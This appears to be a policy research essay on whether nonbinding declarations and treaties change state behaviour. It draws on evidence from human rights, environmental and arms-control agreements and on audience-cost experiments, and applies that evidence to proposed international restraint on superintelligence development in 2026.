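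Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, attributes the lack of improvement in the usual indicators over 35 years to a change in how monitors find and interpret information about abuse. His statistical model treats a country's true level of respect for human rights as unobserved and allows the standard behind the annual reports to change from year to year. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, reports that in the corrected data, countries that ratify UN human rights treaties treat their people better than those that don't.

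Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had anticipated part of this objection. They picked 15 states at random and checked whether the State Department wrote more about torture after a state joined the torture convention. They saw no systematic increase, but their word counts suggest otherwise. For 11 of the 14 states that had joined, the discussion of torture was longer about three years after ratification than three years before, and the average length rose from about 260 words to 550. The reports may have been growing for every country, whether or not it had ratified. But a general increase would follow from Fariss's argument, and it could explain why the harmful effect of treaties weakened once Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years.

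David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov have questioned whether the reporting standard changed in the way Fariss supposes, and whether human rights have improved at all. Hathaway's model already allowed for a steady worldwide trend, so a gradual tightening of standards can't easily account for all of her results. Even if Fariss is right about the data, ratification may still correlate with good conduct because governments that respect rights are more willing to ratify. Fariss's work therefore removes much of the reason to think that treaties make abuse worse, but is weaker evidence that they reduce it.

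### Where treaties help, and how soon

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argues that treaties work mainly through a country's own politics. Ratification can put an issue on a legislature's agenda, give people a law to cite in court, and help campaigners recruit supporters. She finds the largest benefits in countries that are partly democratic or moving toward democracy. People in a stable dictatorship may badly want to enforce a treaty but can't organize safely. In a long-established democracy, there is less need to organize because most of the rights are already secure.

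Courts also need evidence to enforce a treaty. Yonatan Lupu, in *Best Evidence* (2013), found that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights improved respect for freedoms such as speech and religion, but not protection from torture or political killing. A newspaper can show a judge the order that closed it, but a prisoner tortured in a police station depends on evidence that the police control.

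Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, looked for a delayed effect of treaties in the countries that need reform most. Because a government may need years to train judges and police, and progress may come in bursts, they tested each delay from one to 15 years separately, using data on 182 states from 1976 to 2003. Earlier studies had mostly tested for change in the year of ratification or the next, or had assumed that the effect builds steadily. Across all states, the treaty on civil and political rights was linked to less repression where democracy or civil society was stronger, as Simmons would expect.

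The results were much worse for states that were already repressive when they ratified. Neither that treaty nor the torture convention had an effect distinguishable from zero at any of the 15 delays. The most violent governments had about a 50% chance of improving, with or without a treaty. More democracy or a stronger civil society did not reliably change this. The treaties might have kept some of these governments from getting worse, but the test would not have counted that as reform.

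Nobody has measured how long states typically take to change their behavior after signing an agreement, so there is no such figure to use as a forecast for AI. In the best-known slow success, the Soviet concessions that followed the Helsinki Final Act came more than ten years later, and only after a new leader took power. A statistical average can miss such cases if they are rare, but it still suggests that a government shouldn't count on them.

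Most researchers now accept that treaties can improve conduct where independent courts, opposition parties or organized groups can use them against the government, and do little where these are absent. This view fits much of the evidence. The studies conflict partly because they average over very different countries, measure abuse differently and handle selection differently. Selection may also explain some of the apparent benefit of treaties in countries with independent courts, since these countries are also the most likely to ratify in good faith.

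### Promises between competitors

Human rights treaties govern how a state treats its own citizens. When a government breaks one, other states usually lose nothing directly, and mistreating their own citizens in return would hardly punish it. The signatories of an AI restraint norm would be competing with each other, so agreements on money, pollution and weapons are a better comparison.

In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons tested whether governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules keep their promise not to restrict payments for ordinary transactions such as imports. Across 133 countries, observed for about 20 years on average, those that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she accounted for the obvious economic reasons for doing so. Violations are easy to see and may deter investors, so governments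 have reasons to comply that they lack with human rights treaties.

Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that governments accepted Article VIII when they were already prepared to keep to it. After allowing for this, she found that the commitment itself did little to constrain them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared more closely matched countries and still found an effect. Even with good data and visible violations, careful researchers disagreed about how much of the difference was due to selection.

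A clearer example is the 1985 UN protocol under which countries promised to cut sulfur emissions, which cause acid rain, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. All 21 parties met the target, and together they cut emissions by more than half. Britain refused to join, yet its emissions fell by roughly a third over the same period. Many of the members had other reasons for their cuts. West Germany had ordered its power plants to reduce emissions in 1983, France was expanding nuclear power, and heavy industry collapsed across Eastern Europe after 1989.

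In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova tried to separate the protocol's effect from these other causes. They found that the countries that ratified it had made large cuts, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect on emissions. Compliance was perfect, yet there was little or no sign that the protocol had constrained anyone. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, although giving up a little money to meet a sulfur target is much easier than forgoing a weapon.

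The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to a superintelligence ban because it forbids most of its members, about 185 states without nuclear weapons, to build something that could give them power over rivals. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), which leaves about 97% without such a finding. But only about 30 countries are known to have explored building a bomb, so most of the others did not have to change their plans to keep their promise.

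Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated governments' underlying preferences and compared members with nonmembers that had similar preferences. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the most encouraging result for supporters of an AI ban, because it concerns a promise not to build something that matters to national security. But it depends on how well a government's secret preferences can be estimated. Inspections and alliances also helped to restrain many members, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, did not stop the Soviet program.

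### What carries over to AI

Rivalry could make an AI ban easier to enforce than a ban on torture. The United States and China would each have a strong interest in catching the other violating the ban, and both have large intelligence services. Each could also threaten to restart its own program if the other did so, the kind of punishment that sustains cooperation in the model used by Downs and colleagues.

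But the threat would have little effect if a short lead in superintelligence were decisive. If superintelligence gave a smaller or slower advantage, the lessons from trade and arms control would apply better.

The domestic route would be harder to use for AI than for human rights. Courts in some countries can apply a ratified treaty, but the AI declarations aren't binding, so a judge usually has nothing to enforce unless a legislature turns the promise into law. A court would also need evidence about projects inside companies and classified laboratories, which would be hard to get, as Lupu found with evidence of torture. Opposition parties might not help either, because a party that objects to torture at home may accuse the government of weakness if it slows AI development while a rival state continues.

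These obstacles differ between countries. If an American government made a binding promise, American courts, states and campaign groups could use it to press the government to comply. China has far fewer independent institutions that could hold its government to an AI commitment, and the evidence from repressive states gives little reason to expect a Chinese signature alone to change much. Compliance would depend more on inspections and the threat of an American response. European countries have the courts and organized groups that make treaties effective, but the largest frontier developers are mostly outside their territory.

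Most states could comply with a superintelligence ban from the day they signed it, because they have no frontier developers. To learn whether the ban changed behavior, researchers would need to study the few governments that could support a serious attempt to build superintelligence. They would need to know what those governments had planned before signing, and whether any of them then canceled a project, refused a license or withheld money that it would otherwise have provided.

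## Whether audiences punish inconsistency

Rhetorical entrapment works only if someone punishes a government for breaking its word. Political scientists call the resulting loss of support or standing an audience cost. The audience may be voters, a ruling party or other governments.

James Fearon popularized the idea in 1994 to explain how democracies bargain in crises. A leader who threatens war in public will lose support at home by backing down, so the opponent has more reason to believe the threat. Similarly, a rival could have more trust in a president's promise not to build superintelligence if voters would punish the president for breaking it.

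These costs are hard to observe. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty for breaking a commitment tend not to make one, so most of the broken commitments on record are ones that leaders thought they could break without a heavy penalty. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) explains that survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random whether a hypothetical leader backs down. The audience cost is the difference in average approval between respondents told that the leader backed down and those told that the leader did not.

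### Experiments on empty threats

Michael Tomz reported the best-known experiment in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked 1,127 American adults to judge how a president handled one country's invasion of another. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the United States stayed out in both stories.

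Some of those respondents may have disliked the threat itself. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) therefore distinguishes the penalty for inconsistency from a "belligerence cost", the penalty for threatening force at all. Suppose that 50% of people approve of a president who stays out, 44% of one who threatens and follows through, and 30% of one who threatens and backs down. Tomz's comparison would give a penalty of 20 points, but six would be for belligerence and 14 for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that earlier experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties varies considerably with a leader's constituency. A government that endorses a superintelligence taboo threatens nobody, so only the penalty for inconsistency would apply.

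*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) found that presidents lose less support for abandoning a vague threat than a specific one. Most AI declarations are vague, so their signatories probably risk little. The penalty for inconsistency is also likely to be smaller outside a survey. In *War Public References and Survey Experiments* (2024), one contributor points out that people may forget a leader's words or never hear them.

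### A broken promise of restraint

A promise not to build superintelligence is more like a promise to stay out of a war than a threat to join one. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both in *Backing Out or Backing In?* In the summer of 2014, they recruited 2,226 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them an invasion story like Tomz's. In some versions, a president who changed course cited new information that the change was in the national interest and added that military experts agreed.

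| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | 53% | not tested |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

Among presidents who sent troops, those who had promised to stay out were 12 points less popular than those who had threatened to intervene. The policy was the same in both stories, so the gap measures the effect of the broken promise. It is about half the 22-point penalty for an empty threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have heard "stay out" as "stay out for now", in which case sending troops later was not a clear breach. A government could leave itself the same room to change course if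 it promised not to build superintelligence but did not say for how long or under what conditions.

With new information, the 12-point penalty shrank to two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once a president had made the promise, keeping it earned 51% approval and breaking it 41%, but breaking it with a good explanation also earned 51%. In this experiment, a good explanation removed the whole domestic incentive to keep the promise.

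Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had found a similar effect for threats in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). Approval was 33% for a president who never got involved and 39% for one who made a threat and then withdrew it because of new information. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the empty threat lowered the president's approval.

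Citing new information did less to repair trust in later promises. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, breaking the promise to stay out raised by more than 30 points the share of respondents who thought other countries would doubt future American promises, and citing new information reduced this only modestly. A government that broke a promise on AI might therefore keep its voters' support but still find other countries less willing to believe its next promise. However, the respondents were Americans guessing what foreigners would think, and 86% of them were under 44, roughly twice the share among American adults.

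### Do real publics care?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They give four main reasons. Leaders avoid commitments that would tie their hands. The public cares more about a policy's results than about whether it matches an earlier statement. The public also cares about the country's honor and resolve whether or not a leader has made an explicit threat. And authoritarian governments that receive a democracy's threats don't see audience costs as the theory assumes.

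The Eisenhower administration said that it would respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", so almost any response would be consistent with the threat. A leader who has made a more specific threat can still claim that it did not cover the opponent's action, or that the response will come later. A government accused of building superintelligence could likewise say that its system does not meet the definition, or that it will add the promised controls before switching the system on.

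Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also reinterpreted the Fashoda crisis of 1898, which others had used to support the theory. Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, on the Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which seemed to leave him unable to back down. But the public and part of his cabinet had been demanding a hard line before he published anything, so retreating would have angered them even if he had kept the letters secret.

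Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014), a survey experiment about a trade agreement, found something similar. Learning that a policy broke the agreement mattered mainly to people who didn't already have strong views about trade.

Defenders of audience-cost theory reply that leaders avoid the most dangerous bluffs, so history contains few of the cases that would show the largest penalties. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders sometimes do abandon threats, and that anyone can see what happens to those leaders. They think surveys exaggerate the effect by drawing attention to a broken threat in a way that news coverage may not.

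Both sides are probably partly right. People do dislike inconsistency when they notice it and the policy is otherwise the same, but in politics the policy usually differs too, and most people care more about that. Snyder and Borghard also studied only threats made during crises, not promises made years in advance. A signed ban on superintelligence would be easier to quote than a crisis threat, and it might matter most where the public already wants restraint, because people there could complain about a specific breach.

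### Shaming a government that half complies

Experiments on the 2015 Paris climate agreement offer a closer parallel to the AI declarations, since countries set their own nonbinding targets under the agreement and social pressure is the means of enforcement. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked national samples of Americans how they would react if other countries criticized the United States over the agreement. Foreign criticism raised support for complying, which gave politicians somewhat more reason to comply.

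The criticism worked better when the United States had partly complied than when it had done nothing or fully complied. Even then, a government could weaken the effect by responding to the criticism. If AI is similar, foreign critics have a better chance of influencing Britain or France, which have done some of what they promised, than of influencing a government that has openly rejected restraint.

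In *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (2019), Tingley and Tomz found that Americans were much more willing to support emissions controls in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris Agreement. A voluntary promise may therefore create support for a policy as well as expose a government that abandons it. This runs against Brunsson's expectation that talk satisfies people who would otherwise demand action. However, the finding comes from a survey, and respondents did not have to pay for the emissions controls.

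People who work on climate policy also expect shaming to matter. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts who had registered for UN climate conferences. It found that 77% agreed with using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. The AI declarations have no such system, so critics must collect the evidence themselves.

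### Why people dislike hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and three colleagues, argues that people often judge a hypocrite more harshly than an open wrongdoer because the hypocrite sends a false signal. A tax evader who condemns tax evasion implies that they pay their own taxes, and so gets credit for honesty they don't deserve. In five studies, the researchers found that condemning a wrong improved people's view of the speaker's own conduct more than directly claiming to behave well did. Participants also judged hypocrites more negatively than people who had simply lied about their conduct.

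They did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned a wrong but admitted doing it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated wrong did not help.

These were judgments about individuals, and people may not apply them to states. If they do, a government that signed a superintelligence taboo and hid its own project would anger people far more than one that announced both. President Macron called for stronger oversight of AI and said in the same speech that France intended to compete, so his call for oversight was not much of a false signal. Entrapment would also be easier to escape, because a government could avoid much of the anger by admitting that it was still building. A government that denounced a rival's superintelligence project while secretly running its own would take a greater risk.

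### Other governments as the audience

Foreign governments can refuse to cooperate with a leader they can't vote out. In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (2009), the American political scientist Martha Finnemore argues that even the strongest state benefits when others accept its leadership as legitimate, because it doesn't have to bribe or coerce them each time. To gain that acceptance, the state has to profess principles that others share, and it loses some legitimacy when it flagrantly breaks them. Finnemore thinks some hypocrisy is unavoidable because the state's principles conflict with each other and with its interests. A little hypocrisy lets it keep professing a principle that it can't always follow.

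Finnemore and Henry Farrell applied this to leaks in *The End of Hypocrisy* (2013), written after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed its surveillance programs. Many foreign officials already suspected that the United States was spying on them, but could overlook it until the documents provided proof. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, then postponed a state visit to Washington, and American complaints about Chinese hacking became less persuasive. Farrell and Finnemore argued that the United States would have to change either its conduct or its rhetoric to bring the two closer together.

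Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures led the United States to make real but limited changes to its surveillance. President Obama extended some privacy protections to foreigners in January 2014, and in 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Spying on other governments continued. The clearest changes protected Americans, who could vote in US elections.

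A leak about a secret superintelligence project could have a similar effect, but only if the government had promised not to have one. The Trump administration has avoided that risk by openly rejecting international restraint. Finnemore's argument implies that if Washington later asked other governments to give up superintelligence while American companies kept working on it, those governments would cooperate less willingly, and Washington would have to rely more on pressure or payment.

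### Who wants restraint on AI

The public in several democracies favors more restraint than its government has promised. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*, a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% favored fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

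Gallup got a similar result with a different question. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey of 3,128 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9% preferred faster development. The French survey that CeSIA discusses suggests that this preference is not limited to Americans.

These answers show what people want, but not whether they would punish a politician for breaking a promise. Snyder and Borghard argue that what people want matters more. But its influence depends on how many people are paying attention. According to *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations*, the audience for an obscure issue consists of interest groups and the attentive public. Other voters, who tend to know less about the issue and care more about national honor, join only as it becomes prominent.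 On AI, some of these voters might demand that the government keep its word, and others that it not lose to China.

Disapproval also has to reach people who can act on it. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) therefore examines expectations and political institutions as well as citizens' attitudes. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum 2010) adds that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out.

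By these standards, voters in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands could punish their governments for going back on what they signed in September 2026. US voters could do the same, but their government has made no promise about superintelligence. If a president made one and broke it, party loyalty would not necessarily protect them. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf note in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that earlier studies consistently found that respondents disapproved of leaders who damaged the country's credibility, whatever the respondents' party.

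China has promised to keep AI under human control, but its citizens might never learn of a breach because its press is not free. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many authoritarian leaders still face an audience of party or military elites who can remove them. Chinese elites might punish Xi Jinping for an AI accident. They seem less likely to punish him for building too capable a model, particularly if they see the United States as a rival that won't stop.

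### When a rival's progress becomes the excuse

A government that wanted to abandon a ban on superintelligence would probably say that a rival was close to building it. That claim is almost exactly the kind of new information that made voters forgive a broken promise in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. It would also appeal to people who care more about policy than consistency, since many supporters of a ban would not want their country to be the only one following it.

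The president in that experiment could also cite the agreement of military experts. AI experts would be more likely to disagree in public, and some of those who have called for a prohibition would surely challenge the government's claim. But in a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' support separately and found that each reduced the penalty on its own, with intelligence having slightly more effect. A government that cited new intelligence might therefore face a smaller penalty even if experts disputed its claim.

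A claim about a rival's progress might also be false. In the late 1950s, many American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Progress toward superintelligence would be harder to photograph than large missile launchers in fixed places, so a mistaken or invented claim about it could last longer.

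If audiences readily accept this excuse, they impose little of the penalty that made restraint easier to sustain in the worked game. States could make the excuse harder to use by agreeing in advance what evidence of a rival's breach would release them from the ban and who would examine it. Voters would then not have to rely only on their own government's word.

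## How to tell cover from early constraint, and how much time there is

For the first few years after signing, a government that uses its endorsement as cover may look the same as one that the endorsement is slowly constraining, or one that is waiting for its rivals to act. All three praise the norm and keep developing advanced AI. To tell them apart, an observer needs signs that would be common in one case and rare in the others.

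Suppose an observer thinks the three explanations are equally likely, and the government's leader then praises the norm in a speech. If the chance of such a speech is 80% under cover, 90% under slow constraint and 80% under conditional restraint, the probability of slow constraint rises only from 33% to 36%. Now suppose the government instead offers to open a large data center to foreign inspectors if a rival does the same, and the chances of this offer are 5%, 30% and 60% respectively. The probability of cover falls to 5%, and that of conditional restraint rises to 63%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an observer can learn more from one offer of inspection than from many speeches.

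### Measuring the strength of a norm

Michal Ben-Josef Hirsch and Jennifer Dixon, in *Conceptualizing and Assessing Norm Strength in International Relations* (2021), define a norm's strength as the extent of collective expectations about a principled idea. They assess it by how widely states accept the idea in what they say (concordance) and how far states have built it into treaties, laws and organizations (institutionalization). They leave compliance out of the measure so that researchers can ask separately whether a strong norm changes what states do.

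That is sensible, but it means both indicators can be high even when a state's endorsement is cover. In 1975 the ban on biological weapons had wide support and a treaty in force, while the Soviet Union was expanding its secret program.

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, in *Norms under Challenge* (2019), use four indicators: concordance, compliance, implementation in national rules, and how other states react to violations. The last two are the most useful here. Governments can comply with a norm for unrelated reasons, as many did when they cut sulfur emissions, but they have fewer such reasons to write its terms into law or criticize a friendly government for breaking it.

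Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020) also separates disputes about whether a norm applies to a case from disputes about whether it is valid. Arguing over application can clarify a norm, while widespread rejection of its validity weakens it. A signatory that says its new data center falls outside a ban is disputing application, whereas President Trump disputes validity when he rejects international control of AI.

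### What an excuse reveals

The International Court of Justice treated excuses as evidence in Nicaragua's 1984 case against the United States. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbors and armed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. American officials said they were helping to defend El Salvador, where Nicaragua was supplying rebels. In June 1986 the court rejected this defense and ruled that the United States had violated the customary rules against using force and intervening in other countries.

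To reach that ruling, they had to decide whether such rules existed when states broke them so often. They reasoned that when a state acts against a recognized rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, that defense serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule," whether or not the exception applies.

But a rule can exist without restraining the state that appeals to it. Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. An excuse therefore shows that a government still feels it has to answer to the norm, which is compatible with all three positions. The content of the excuse is more informative. A government could claim that any system is "not yet" superintelligent, but if it names a rival's breach, publishes the evidence and offers to stop when the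 rival does, others can check its excuse.

### Six signs

| Sign | If endorsement is cover | If endorsement slowly constrains | If restraint is conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | The government drops only what it would have dropped anyway | It delays or shrinks projects, or opens them to inspection, while rivals continue | It does so only when rivals do the same |
| Domestic law | Ministers cite the declaration in speeches but not in legislation | Parliament turns it into duties and pays a regulator to enforce them | The duties depend on what rivals do |
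| Excuses for a breach | They would excuse almost anything | They become narrower as critics reject them | They cite a rival's breach and say what would end the exception |
| Allies | They say nothing, often because they do the same | They criticize the breach, and the government changes something | They mainly blame the state that broke the norm first |
| Secrecy | The government hides forbidden work, or redefines it and works openly | Secrecy gives way to disclosure or cancellation | The government shows rivals enough to prove that it is holding back |
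| Verification | It refuses, or offers only sites with nothing to hide | It accepts some checks without asking for the same in return | It offers access in exchange for equal access |

Secrecy is the hardest of these signs to interpret. A government usually hides only what it expects others to object to, so a hidden project suggests both that the government is breaking the norm and that the norm has some force. The trend over several years is more informative than a single discovery.

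Delays are also ambiguous. A data center may have opened a year late because it lacked a grid connection. Budget papers, court filings and testimony from former officials could show whether the state's endorsement of restraint contributed to the delay.

Accepting verification is the best single sign that a government is sincere about restraint, because it is the kind of costly signal Kydd describes. Refusing it is weaker evidence of insincerity, since a sincere government might reject inspections that covered only its own side.

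### The Paris Call after a month

Support for the Paris Call has grown quickly, from six states on November 9, 2026 to at least 17 two weeks later. This growth increases concordance, the indicator that is least useful for distinguishing the three positions.

The Call is weak on verification. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that no international authority can order a developer to suspend a model, and that developers keep operational control of oversight for now. Researchers want deep access to the systems, while companies say too much openness would expose vulnerabilities and sensitive data. One would expect weak verification if the Call were cover, but also if it were a first text that governments meant to strengthen, so it counts only slightly in the skeptics' favor.

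Projects have not visibly changed either. Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains, energy and infrastructure that advanced AI needs, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026). Britain and Japan, which attended the Paris meeting but were not among the first to sign the Paris Call, signed this declaration. The Netherlands was reportedly expected to follow. It could consistently support both texts, because the Paris Call endorses building advanced AI.

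The Dutch foreign ministry published the Call as a "diplomatic statement" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). For the endorsement to begin constraining the Netherlands, other parts of the government would have to apply it, for example when they write rules for AI companies or decide on export licenses.

It is too early to judge most of the other signs. A month is not enough time to pass a law. Nobody has yet made a detailed public case that a signatory state broke the Call, so allies have had nothing to criticize and governments have had nothing to excuse.

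The signatories gave critics a reason not to wait too long. In the text that the Élysée published, they call for "tangible and immediate results" in several areas, including verification and incident reporting. Even if "immediate" generously allows a year, the public repository they promised should contain evaluations by November 2027, including some that embarrass a signatory's own companies. An empty repository would favor the skeptics, but if France published a bad result for Mistral, which it wants to see compete with American developers, that would be real evidence of constraint.

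### The US-China channel after ten weeks

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is less detailed than the Paris Call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of November 17, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The two governments had also promised another round of their AI dialogue in November. The caption on Gilad Abiri's November 24 commentary in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still described the round as set for that month.

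Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the channel would first require each government to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. These steps would be useful signs of implementation because outsiders could see at least the reporting rules, but they wouldn't require either country to build less AI.

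Conduct on chips has become more competitive. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said after the trip that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He did not say what the US would give up in return for Chinese limits, though a government practicing conditional restraint would be expected to.

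The meeting did produce the unwritten understanding on military AI. Bessent said that under it, no major military operation should start without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither side could therefore prove a breach, and a side that committed one would not need an excuse.

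Trump may also have given critics something to quote. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that he said he and Xi both want AI regulations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The statements are compatible if he meant that each country should regulate itself. If he says again that he wants regulations, American legislators could ask him which ones.

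The channel can be explained without any of the three positions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments would want to know quickly that such an attack was an accident, even if neither had any interest in restraint. How they use the channel could reveal more. A government that reported an embarrassing failure in one of its leading models would give its rival useful information, which a government that wanted only to appear cooperative would avoid doing.

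Another test is whether the AI channel stays open during a serious dispute between the two governments, which can't be known until one occurs. Under an older agreement, the American and Chinese militaries have held regular talks since 1998 to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. China suspended them in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two militaries therefore went without these talks for 20 months, at a time when an accident would have been especially dangerous.

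### How long norms take and how fast AI is moving

METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was released eight months before the Bletchley summit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times as long. Over roughly the same period, governments went from their first nonbinding declaration to their fourth. However, METR's tasks are mostly in software, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

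Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued from 16 hours in March 2026, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the second half of 2028. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast of superintelligence. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a roughly 60% chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. Anthropic sells AI but has also asked for slower development.

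The slow forecasts are about 20 years later. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition, which required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, between the fast and slow forecasts.

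States have not endorsed a ban on superintelligence, so the lag for such a norm has not begun. They could endorse one at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, where British prime minister Andy Burnham wants a "pact" on AI. He would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what form the pact would take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays Politico. The table applies the lags of earlier norms to the optimistic case in which the pact includes a ban on developing superintelligence. The fast date is 2028 and the slow one is 2050.

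| Earlier norm | Lag | Same lag from 2027 | In time for 2028? | In time for 2050? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons: first UN resolution (1946) to US leaders treating a taboo as an obstacle (1953) | 7 years | 2034 | No | Yes |
| EU enlargement: end of communist rule in Eastern Europe (1989) to membership talks (1998) | 9 years | 2036 | No | Yes |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) to the first major Soviet concessions (1986) | 11 years | 2038 | No | Yes |
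| Atomic weapons: first UN resolution (1946) to US officials barely considering nuclear use (1991) | 45 years | 2072 | No | No |

If the ban took as long to affect conduct as Helsinki did, it would begin to do so 12 years before the slow forecast for superintelligence or ten years after the fast one. Counting from Bletchley would bring that change forward only to 2034. Two people who agree about how norms work could therefore still disagree about whether a weak declaration is worth signing, because one expects superintelligence decades later than the other.

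The table probably understates how long norms take to change conduct, because it includes only cases in which conduct eventually changed. A ban would also have to take effect before a state began its decisive project, not when the system first worked. There could be more time than the forecasts imply, since superintelligence might come well after AI that matches professionals. But the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

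### What could speed a norm up

Accidents and crises can shorten the wait for an agreement. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbors. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

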